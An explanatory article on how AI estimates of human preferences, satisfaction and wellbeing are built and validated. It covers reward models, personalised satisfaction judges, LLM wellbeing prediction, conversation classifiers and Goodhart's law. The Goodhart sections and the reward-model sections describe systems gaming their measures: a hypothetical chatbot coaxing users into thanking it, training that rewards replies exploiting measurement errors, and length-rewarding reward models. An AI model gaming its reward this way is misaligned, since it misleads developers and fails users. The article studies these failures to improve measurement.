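# Validating AI estimates of human preferences, satisfaction and wellbeing

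## Preferences, satisfaction and wellbeing as targets for AI

Companies that build chatbots, recommender systems and other AI products rely on numerical measures of which of two answers a user prefers, whether a conversation met the user's needs, and whether months of use leave someone better or worse off. They train systems to increase these numbers, use them to rank versions of a product, and monitor them for signs of trouble. Developers can't observe preferences, satisfaction or wellbeing directly, so they collect a proxy, a measurable quantity such as a click, a star rating or a survey answer, in place of the target, the thing they want to know about. An AI system learns from proxies to produce estimates, such as a predicted rating for an answer that nobody has rated yet or the label "satisfied" on a transcript. Validating an estimate means finding out how closely it follows its target,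 and for which uses that is close enough.

Much of the difficulty in validating these estimates comes from the targets. Preference, satisfaction and wellbeing are distinct, though they sound like near-synonyms and much AI practice treats them that way.

### Three targets and how people measure them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, which makes it something in a person's mind. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choice alone, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not adopt his definition, but AI developers in effect use it, because choices are the data they have. In AI work, a preference is what a person chooses, or says they would choose, between options.

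Satisfaction is a person's judgement of how well an answer, a session or a service met their needs. It requires no alternative: a user can be satisfied with a reply and still have preferred a different one, had they seen it. (Life satisfaction, despite the name, is a measure of wellbeing.)

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families:

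- Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Its best-known difficulty is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would feed you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing, and which many people say they would refuse.
- Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The trouble is wants like those of an adolescent who, furious with his mother, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Defenders therefore count only desires about one's life as a whole, or desires one would have if fully informed.
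- Objective list theories hold that some things, friendship and knowledge for instance, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this élitist.

Economists moved from pleasure to preference largely because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, while choices can be observed directly. AI developers inherited this focus on preferences, but few philosophers defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better.

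Survey researchers instead ask people about their wellbeing. *Measuring subjective well-being* (OECD, 2025) distinguishes three components: life evaluation, affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (roughly, a sense of living well and with purpose). *Core and extended survey modules* (OECD, 2025) recommends questions for each. The life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the instructions to interviewers specify a considered judgement rather than a mood. For purpose, people rate how worthwhile the things they do in life are. For feelings, they rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they were yesterday. The OECD recommends the feelings questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, since any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. For the same reason, a single day's chats may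 be a poor guide to a user's wellbeing.

These components fit the philosophers' theories only loosely. Even the purpose question measures how worthwhile people feel their lives are, whereas an objective list theorist would want to examine the lives themselves. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and social connections. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people fare without work, notes that dimensions of wellbeing overlap but often respond differently to outside factors. A product could therefore improve one dimension without changing another.

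### How far the targets come apart

If people always chose what they expected to be best for their wellbeing, the distinction between preferences and wellbeing would matter less. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this on 2,699 respondents: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students. Each respondent read hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to take a job paying 80,000 dollars with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night or one paying 140,000 dollars with about 6. Some respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them the happier life, while others answered only one question.

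The answers coincided 83 percent of the time on average, and predicted wellbeing was by far the best single predictor of choice. But agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, and it was lowest in scenarios that resembled the important decisions in the students' own lives. People were more likely to choose the option with more money than to predict that it would make them happier. Sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status also all helped explain choices that predicted wellbeing did not. Because the study compared choices with predicted wellbeing, it does not capture the further gap between choices and actual wellbeing when people predict wrongly.

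Satisfaction ratings can also fail to reflect whether people got what they needed. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied AI customer-service agents on retail and airline tasks with simulated customers, using a largely automatic check of whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Three annotators who did not know the results rated 150 transcripts. Of the conversations they rated as satisfied, 57.5 percent had failed the task, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so conversations with good ratings were no more likely to have succeeded. A real customer still waiting for a refund might be harsher than an annotator reading a transcript, so the exact figure probably does not apply to real customers. The general pattern might still hold, since in a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, 38.7 percent of those that people rated 8 out of 10 or higher were verifiably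 incorrect.

### From a life to a training signal

Suppose someone quarrels with a friend and asks a chatbot to draft an angry message. The draft is sharp and well written, so the user gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. A week later the friend has stopped replying and the user regrets sending the message, but the developer's logs contain only the thumbs-up.

Between the user's wellbeing and whatever the developer's model learns there are three links, and a different error can enter at each.

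The link from wellbeing to satisfaction with the session is open to a *horizon error*, in which the user judges the session before its consequences arrive. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that standard training builds in this error, because raters compare responses within a single session, while regret or progress towards a goal shows up days or weeks later. But the user may have known the message would cost them the friendship and wanted to stand up for themselves anyway, in which case later regret may not be the right measure either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that preferences mix people's values with other signals, and that a choice alone does not separate them.

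From satisfaction to the rating or click, there is room for a *reporting error*. A thumbs-up might express approval of the prose, relief at having an ally, or habit. A user who felt uneasy about the draft may press nothing and drop out of the data. It is tempting to think that volume cures this. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why it may not. Write a measurement as the true value plus an error:

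$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Averaging many measurements recovers $h$ if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but not if they are mostly in one direction. Their example is self-reported height on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height and men overstate it more. Averaging a million profiles would give a precise but wrong answer. Averaging a million thumbs-ups would too, if people gave them before they came to regret anything.

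The last link, from ratings to a trained model, admits a *learning error*. Developers commonly fit a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score answers. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, the usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they pick an option with a probability that rises with its value to them. For two drafts A and B this gives

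$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

where $U$ is the value of a draft to the person and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the better one (at zero they toss a coin). Say three in four angry users pick the sharp draft over a milder one. With $\beta$ at 1, the fitted model puts the sharp draft ahead by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, however many of them are sorry later. The formula treats mistakes as random noise, and anger isn't random. It pushes the same way each time, so the model books it as value. Choices alone cannot fix this: Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour fits equally well with a person who pursues their preferences imperfectly and with one who systematically works against them, unless the modeller adds assumptions from outside. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods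 treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, which would carry the angry user's choice over to the same user in a calmer week, and to everybody else.

Regret is hard to record because it appears late and rarely in the data, and most users would reveal it only by answering a follow-up. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training drifts towards whichever signal is plentiful and immediate.

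### Testing a measure

Social scientists have long studied things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or intelligence. They call such a thing a construct, and the evidence that a measure captures it construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: the broad background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. They argue that AI practitioners tend to go straight from the concept to the instrument. A developer who wants a "helpful" chatbot does this by adding a thumbs-up button without specifying whether it is meant to measure preference, satisfaction or wellbeing.

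A measure must first be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. Validity requires more than reliability, and they treat it as always a matter of degree. They list seven aspects of validity, from whether the numbers look plausible to what happens when people use them. Five tests cover most of what is needed to validate AI estimates.

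Validation usually starts by checking whether estimates agree with a reference measure, such as self-reports or later behaviour. Self-reports have weaknesses, but the OECD points out that job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce, which is a reason to take those survey answers seriously. Agreement is only as informative as the reference measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for LLM judges, which are large language models that rate text in place of people. Their developers mostly validate them by correlation with human ratings, which may themselves be poorly defined. Bodhwani and colleagues use the phrase "human-validated yet mis-anchored" for measures like the one in the customer-service study, where an LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human panel's satisfaction ratings,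 but those ratings did not show whether the task had succeeded.

Calibration concerns the level of a model's estimates, not how they rank people. Suppose a model predicts life satisfaction of 6, 7 and 8 for three people who report 3, 5 and 8. It ranks them correctly, which is enough to find the person most in need of help. But it would be wrong about how many people have low life satisfaction, which the OECD defines as a score of 4 or below, because it predicts no scores that low and one person reported a 3.

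An estimate can also be accurate on average but wrong about particular groups. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American healthcare models that select patients for extra care by predicting their costs, as a proxy for need. Equally ill people have lower costs if they have poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. A thumbs-up would fail in the same way as a measure of satisfaction if one group of users pressed it out of politeness and another only when delighted. Equal accuracy can mean either that a given score implies the same outcome in every group or that errors fall equally on every group. When a yes-or-no outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both definitions.

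An estimate should also be distinguishable from measures of related things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 standard tests of AI models, says that measures of similar concepts should correlate and measures of dissimilar ones should remain distinguishable. A satisfaction estimate that rises whenever the prose is fluent may be measuring fluency instead. Chehbouni and colleagues report that LLM judges conflate criteria as different as fluency and relevance.

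The fifth test, survival under optimisation, is whether the estimate still follows its target once somebody is trying to raise it. The standard reason for doubt is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when it becomes a goal. For example, when school districts in the United States tied jobs and resources to teacher-effectiveness scores, teachers had reason to teach to the test.

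### Describing people and steering systems

How much that last test matters depends on what the estimate is for. By 2023 close to 90 percent of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data in national household surveys, mainly to monitor trends. If the survey question is slightly off, the government gets a slightly wrong picture, but the people surveyed are unaffected. A developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs-ups, however, changes what it writes until thumbs-ups rise, and training reinforces whatever raises them, including responses that exploit errors in the measure. The angry user's thumbs-up would only slightly overstate how well things are going if the developer were monitoring satisfaction, but when used for training it pushes the chatbot to write more such messages.

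Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, so the same measure can be good enough for description but not for steering. Teams often use an estimated score to choose which version of a product to release, which is a milder form of steering. Bodhwani and colleagues show that an estimate can rank candidates well overall but be unreliable for such decisions. Across 25 agents, the ranking from a judge told to check whether the task was resolved had a 0.94 correlation with the ranking by actual success. But between agents of nearly equal quality, which is the kind of choice a team actually has to make, the judge favoured the worse one 31 percent of the time.

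Researchers also disagree about what AI should steer towards. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, while keeping immediate preference as the target for work such as coding and summarising. They consider the objections that such an assistant would be preachy, that follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive, and that the mode would build in somebody's contested idea of the good life. They respond that users should choose the mode and be able to overrule it, but concede that defaults and labels steer people too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would abandon preference as the target and hold an assistant to the norms of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. On that view, the chatbot in the example should do what a good assistant would do, perhaps write the draft and suggest leaving it until morning. Somebody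 would still have to judge whether a given reply met the norm, and at the scale of a deployed chatbot that judgement would itself be an estimate that needs validation.

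## How AI systems estimate what people want and how they feel

Developers and researchers have four main ways of estimating which answers people prefer, how satisfied they were with a conversation and how well their lives are going. The methods differ most in what they learn from. Some systems learn from choices and ratings that people gave, while others rely on what a language model learned from general text.

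| Method | Input | Training signal | Output | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and one answer | Choices between pairs of answers | A score with no fixed range | Training chatbots |
| Satisfaction predictor | A conversation, sometimes with the user's past ratings | General text, plus past ratings where they exist | A rating, often 1 to 5 | Comparing chatbots |
| Wellbeing predictor | A survey profile or a person's own writing | General text, or other people's survey answers | A life satisfaction score | Filling gaps between surveys |
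| Chat classifier | A whole conversation | General text, plus written definitions | A label such as "moderate attachment" | Monitoring and research |

### Reward models

Developers train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a labeller chats with the model, gets two replies and marks the better one. Companies also show pairs of replies to ordinary users. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

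To turn these choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden strength $p$, and the chance that a person picks A is A's share of the total:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Strengths have to be positive, but a neural network can output any number, so developers write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. The formula becomes

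$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the same formula as the one for the angry user's two drafts, with $\beta$ set to 1.

The scores come from a language model with a small addition. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers before it predicts the next word, and developers add a layer that turns this list, taken at the end of the answer, into a single score. They score both answers in a pair and compute a loss, which is small when the model ranks the pair as the person did:

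$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Training then adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes tend to overfit.

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If they chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17 and training makes a bigger correction. The correction to the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice, which is 0.31 for each person who picks A and 0.69, in the opposite direction, for each who picks B. If 69 out of 100 people choose A, these corrections cancel out. A gap of 0.8 therefore means only that about 69 percent of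 raters would choose A.

A reward score of 1.2 is neither good nor bad in itself, since scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Both answers might be wrong because, as Lambert points out, the rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the alternative shown. And because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data don't show whether a 1.2 on a question about tax is better than a 0.4 on a question about grief. If a developer averaged the reward scores for each day's chats to see whether users were getting happier, the result would partly reflect what people had asked about that day. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces in training, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute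 utility.

Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, much as a recommender system ranks posts by predicted clicks. They can also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a long one. All 100 might lean slightly towards short answers, or 60 might always want short answers and 40 always want long ones. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is the same in both cases, $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. In the second case, a chatbot trained on the score would learn to give short answers to everybody, including the 40 who dislike them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a result by Qin and colleagues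 that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater behind them. Identifying those types requires rankings of three or more answers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead keeps each person's comparisons separate by fitting one Bradley–Terry model per user, but each user then has to supply enough comparisons to train on.

Even one group's preferences may not fit on a single scale. People can prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A if a different feature stands out in each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the data break the model's assumptions, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. If two thirds of people choose each winner in the cycle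 and all three pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives A, B and C equal scores. The reward model would then predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although people had a clear favourite in each. The weighting also means that a developer can change the scores by changing which pairs raters see, even if nobody's preferences change.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Lambert describes labelling forms with up to eight levels, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, but developers have commonly reduced these to a win or loss before training, so the score reflects only how consistently people choose. If 95 percent of raters pick the reply without a typo, the gap in scores is about 2.9, even if none of them minded the typo much. A reply that spares a few people real distress but wins only 60 percent of comparisons leads by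 0.41.

The training data also leaves out what happens after the comparison, such as whether a friend stops replying or the advice turns out to be good. Lambert adds that preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, while the training treats every choice as independent of the others.

### Human ratings, AI feedback and written principles

Collecting human comparisons can cost a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so much of the feedback in post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) now comes from other AI models. The practice became popular with Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. People write a list of principles, and a language model judges which of two answers better fits one of them. A reward model can then learn from these synthetic comparisons as it would from human ones. A model also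 criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and developers train on the rewritten versions.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a paper that uses the same constitution, shows one way such a ranking can work. The prompt contains the full constitution and several candidate responses, and the model has to explain in two or three sentences which response is best, then give that response's number.

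The paper also has a model grade each response against a rubric, a list of separate criteria with weights that developers can adjust. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some items on its rubric are hard rules, such as that there must be exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and others are looser principles, such as that the language should stimulate curiosity. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. (For much of mathematics, developers can reward a correct answer directly and don't need to estimate a preference at all.)

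Rewards often combine human and AI judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question. The reward is higher if the rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and if an LLM judge gives the rubric a good score. It is lower if the rubric is badly formatted. Only the ranking part of the reward depends directly on human comparisons.

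How much each source contributes to the leading chatbots is not public. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role alongside synthetic data made from specifications and constitutions. Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. He cites research in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and most of the rest to AI.

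As a rule of thumb, AI data have less noise than human data but more bias. Collecting more data averages out the noise but not the bias, so an AI rater can be very consistent and still be wrong. For instance, LLM judges are known to prefer their own responses to those of other models.

Written principles also change what the reward estimates. When a model picks the response that best fits a constitution, it estimates agreement with a document that a company wrote, and the user might have chosen a different response. This could be an improvement if the document reflects longer-term interests that the user's clicks don't. But it makes validation harder, because agreement with human raters is no longer clearly the right test.

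### Predicting satisfaction with a conversation

A reward score can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score for the same prompt. A company that wants to know whether a particular user was satisfied needs an estimate with a fixed meaning, such as a rating from 1 to 5. The simplest way to get one is to give an LLM judge the conversation and ask for a rating. Developers can add a few scored examples or a rubric for the task, but the judge needs no further training.

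A generic judge of this kind has no information about the user beyond the conversation. It has to give a two-line recommendation the same score whether the user is delighted by it or finds it useless without steps and links. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tried to fix this by giving the judge each user's past ratings. Chinese-speaking users who had planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant rated each reply from 1 to 5 and gave reasons for low scores. The researchers count a 4 or 5 as satisfied and anything lower as dissatisfied, so the most important distinction is between a 3 and a 4.

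The evaluator first builds a memory of the user. A language model receives the user's profile and their rated conversations from other kinds of task (to predict ratings for travel planning, it might use conversations about recipes and gifts). It groups the replies by score and compares neighbouring groups. It uses the differences between the user's 3s and 4s to describe their threshold for being satisfied, and the differences between their 4s and 5s to describe what they find excellent. For example, one user's 3s might all lack prices, while another's might all be too long. The memory also records the user's average rating, how often they gave each score, their specific requirements and the format they like.

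A judge with this memory in its prompt then rates a new reply. It first checks whether the reply passes the threshold between 3 and 4. If so, it chooses between a 4 and a 5, and if not, it picks a score from 1 to 3 based on how serious the defects are. It also writes a short reason for the rating.

The last step maps the raw scores onto the user's own scale, since a judge can order replies correctly and still be too generous. Wang and colleagues tried two methods. Mean-shift calibration moves all the new scores up or down until their average matches the user's past average, then rounds them. The other method, CDF calibration, keeps only the order of the new scores and looks up the rating at the same position in the user's history:

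$$\tilde{y} = F^{-1}\left(\frac{\text{rank} + 0.5}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of new replies, the rank starts at zero for the lowest-ranked reply, and $F^{-1}$ gives the past rating at the corresponding quantile of the user's distribution.

Suppose a demanding user's ten past ratings were two 2s, four 3s, three 4s and one 5, and the judge gives three new replies 3, 4 and 5. The user's past average is 3.3 and the judge's is 4, so mean-shift calibration subtracts 0.7 from each score and rounds to 2, 3 and 4. CDF calibration places the replies 17, 50 and 83 percent of the way up the user's past ratings, which also gives 2, 3 and 4. Both methods change the middle reply's rating from satisfied to dissatisfied. For a user whose past ratings were four 1s and six 5s, mean-shift calibration still gives 2, 3 and 4, but CDF calibration gives 1, 5 and 5.

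Both corrections assume that the new replies suit the user about as well as the old ones did. Even if the assistant had improved so much that the demanding user would have loved all three replies, the calibrated scores would still be 2, 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on past ratings being a useful reference, and expect them to be most useful within the same kind of task.

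Wang and colleagues use the evaluator to compare chatbots without recruiting new raters. Each chatbot writes the next reply at a fixed point in a real past conversation, and the evaluator predicts how the original user would have rated it. They map the scores through a reference distribution for each user, which preserves differences between chatbots. The evaluator agreed with users' real ratings better than generic judges did, but only modestly, and they present the comparison as a way to screen chatbots before a user study. The comparison covers only one reply, so it can't capture a user who warms to the assistant or gives up on it later.

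### Inferring wellbeing from a profile or a person's own words

Researchers who estimate wellbeing usually want to know about people's lives as a whole, including the lives of people who never use a chatbot. Surveys are expensive and infrequent, and some poorer countries have no good ones. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could estimate people's life satisfaction without asking them about it. The researchers gave four LLMs profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, drawn from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. The profiles included age, income, work, health, marital status, education, country and how much freedom people felt they had. Each LLM predicted the person's life satisfaction, and the researchers compared the prediction with the person's own answer.

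For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary regression, which has the same input and output as the LLMs but is fitted to people's reported life satisfaction. It finds the weight for each characteristic, such as being unemployed or in poor health, that best reproduces those people's answers, then adds up the weights to estimate life satisfaction for other people. The LLMs were not fitted to such answers and had to rely on what their training text associated with a satisfied life. Their errors were larger than the regression's.

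An experiment in the same paper provides some evidence of how LLMs make these predictions. The researchers invented pairs of characteristics, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, and put fabricated research papers in the prompt that linked one to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower. They then asked about people with characteristics worded to fall between the two, which the papers had not mentioned. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 changed gradually as the wording moved from one characteristic towards the other, and the direction reversed when the researchers swapped which one was linked to higher satisfaction. Unrelated text in the same style had no such effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions shifted in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from no effect.

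The models had no evidence about the in-between cases except their wording, so they apparently treated similar phrases as describing things with similar effects on people's lives. This is reasonable when similar wording does reflect similar effects. It goes wrong for topics such as education, which people often write about as a mark of success but which is only weakly linked to life satisfaction after accounting for income, health and marriage. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and the experiment doesn't settle how far today's models do the same.

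The information in a profile also limits what any method can predict. Two people who give identical answers get the same prediction from a regression, even if one is content and the other miserable. At best, the regression predicts the average for people like them, so its predictions vary less than people's actual feelings do.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that LLMs could infer wellbeing from free-text reflections as well as from profiles. The easiest way is to give an LLM a person's writing and ask it for a life satisfaction score. If the writers have also answered a survey question about life satisfaction, researchers can instead train a model to predict their answers from the text, or train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict them from an LLM's internal activations. Training on survey answers bases the estimate on self-reports, whereas asking an LLM directly relies on what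 the model has learned in general about how people who write that way tend to feel.

A profile has the same items for everyone, but people choose what to write in a diary entry or a message to a chatbot, and they mostly write about whatever is on their mind, often a problem. Someone with a good life and a broken boiler may write only about the boiler. Partly to avoid this, the OECD asks people for a considered judgement of their life satisfaction. A model that works from text has to infer that judgement from writing done for another purpose.

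### Labelling feelings and dependence across many chats

Companies that run chatbots have the conversations but usually not the users' survey answers. They can use an LLM to label each conversation for signs of distress, attachment or dependence and then count the labels. Sharma and colleagues did this for 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were studying disempowerment, by which they mean AI use that leaves people with false beliefs, with judgements that aren't really their own or with actions that go against their values. They also labelled conditions that might make this more likely. The process had four stages:

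1. A small, cheap model (Claude Haiku 4.5) filtered out conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent.
2. A larger model (Claude Opus 4.5) rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of several scales.
3. The larger model wrote a short structured summary of the relevant behaviour.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group without quoting anyone, so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats.

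Sharma and colleagues relied mostly on definitions they wrote for each level of each scale, with no training on users' reports of how they felt. Mild attachment means a pleasant routine with the chatbot, moderate means it has begun to replace other relationships, and severe means users no longer know who they are without it. The reliance scale runs from habitual checking to being unable to get through the day without the chatbot. The vulnerability scale covers the user's circumstances, from ordinary stress to an acute crisis.

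Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". This is one of the few ways later regret can show up in a developer's data. The user who lost a friend over an angry message would be counted only if they returned to the same conversation and said so. For that reason, the researchers expect their figures to be underestimates.

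The researchers compared the labels with human ratings of an evaluation set. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that it should have kept. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe". The human raters also worked from the conversations and not from the users' own accounts, so the check shows that the model rates transcripts much as people do, but not whether users who appear attached would describe themselves that way.

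When a label is rare, a classifier can also be accurate overall but wrong about many of the conversations it flags. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is severe, and a classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but about half of its flags would be wrong.

Researchers can also ask their own questions instead of using fixed scales. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups used its tool Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, to study about 250,000 conversations each. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the categories of answers and the percentage of conversations in each. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.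 The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually and creatively than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

One of the groups, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, used the tool to study how people feel while using Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with more positive users, and plain helpfulness with users who seem satisfied. Since Claude judged both sides of each conversation, some of the link could come from how it interprets a friendly exchange. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and could compare those estimates with completion times from an earlier study of software developers. A similar check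 on estimates of feelings would require asking users how they felt.

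## What theory says about optimising an imperfect measure

A satisfaction estimate that agrees well with users' ratings of a thousand ordinary conversations can become unreliable when a developer trains a chatbot on it. Training searches for the replies that score highest, and those replies score highly partly because they are good and partly because the estimate overrates them. As the search intensifies, its results depend more on errors that were too rare to show up in the thousand conversations. Whether users still benefit depends on what those errors are like, how widely the system can search and what the estimate omits.

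### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody relies on them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the better-known wording, about measures that become goals, and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

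Manheim and Garrabrant later split the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also lists:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A company that promotes the support worker with this month's highest customer ratings gets someone who is probably good and probably also had easy customers.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Even if people who talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes a day feel better for it, six hours a day might make them feel worse.
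- Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the target move together without the proxy causing the target. Satisfied users often write "thanks", but a chatbot that coaxes people into thanking it hasn't satisfied them. (The surrogate paradox in medicine, where a treatment improves a marker of health and harms the patient, is a close relative.)
- Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody who games the proxy. Staff whose pay depends on ratings can send the survey only to customers who left happy.

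*Embedded Agency* treats regressional failures as the easiest to correct, since a developer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply only once the system is optimising hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure in reward models: if informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper's measurements do not cover adversarial gaming, because the models tested were too weak for it, and the paper warns against extrapolating the results to stronger models.

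### Picking the best of 100

A chatbot might draft 100 replies to a message and send the one with the highest estimated satisfaction. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, is one of the simplest forms of optimisation. In this example, estimated and actual satisfaction are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.6. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages.

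The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of the estimate goes with 0.6 standard deviations of actual satisfaction, so

$$E[\text{target}] = 0.6 \times 2.5 = 1.5$$

The estimate is too high by one standard deviation, but the user is still far better off than with a reply picked at random. The chosen reply is worse than average only 3 or 4 times in 100. With 10,000 drafts, the estimate is about 3.9 and the true value about 2.3, so both the overestimate and the user's gain grow. With noise of this kind, the score is still useful for choosing a reply even though it overestimates how good that reply will be.

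Selecting the highest-scoring replies also makes the estimate look worse than it is. Among the top 1 percent of replies, the correlation between estimated and actual satisfaction is only about 0.23, because those replies barely differ in score. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation shrinks to zero as selection tightens. They call the effect benign if the goal still keeps rising. A developer who tested the estimate only on the top replies might reject a useful measure. The customer-service judge that ranked 25 agents well but often chose wrongly between close rivals had a similar problem.

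### Rare, large errors

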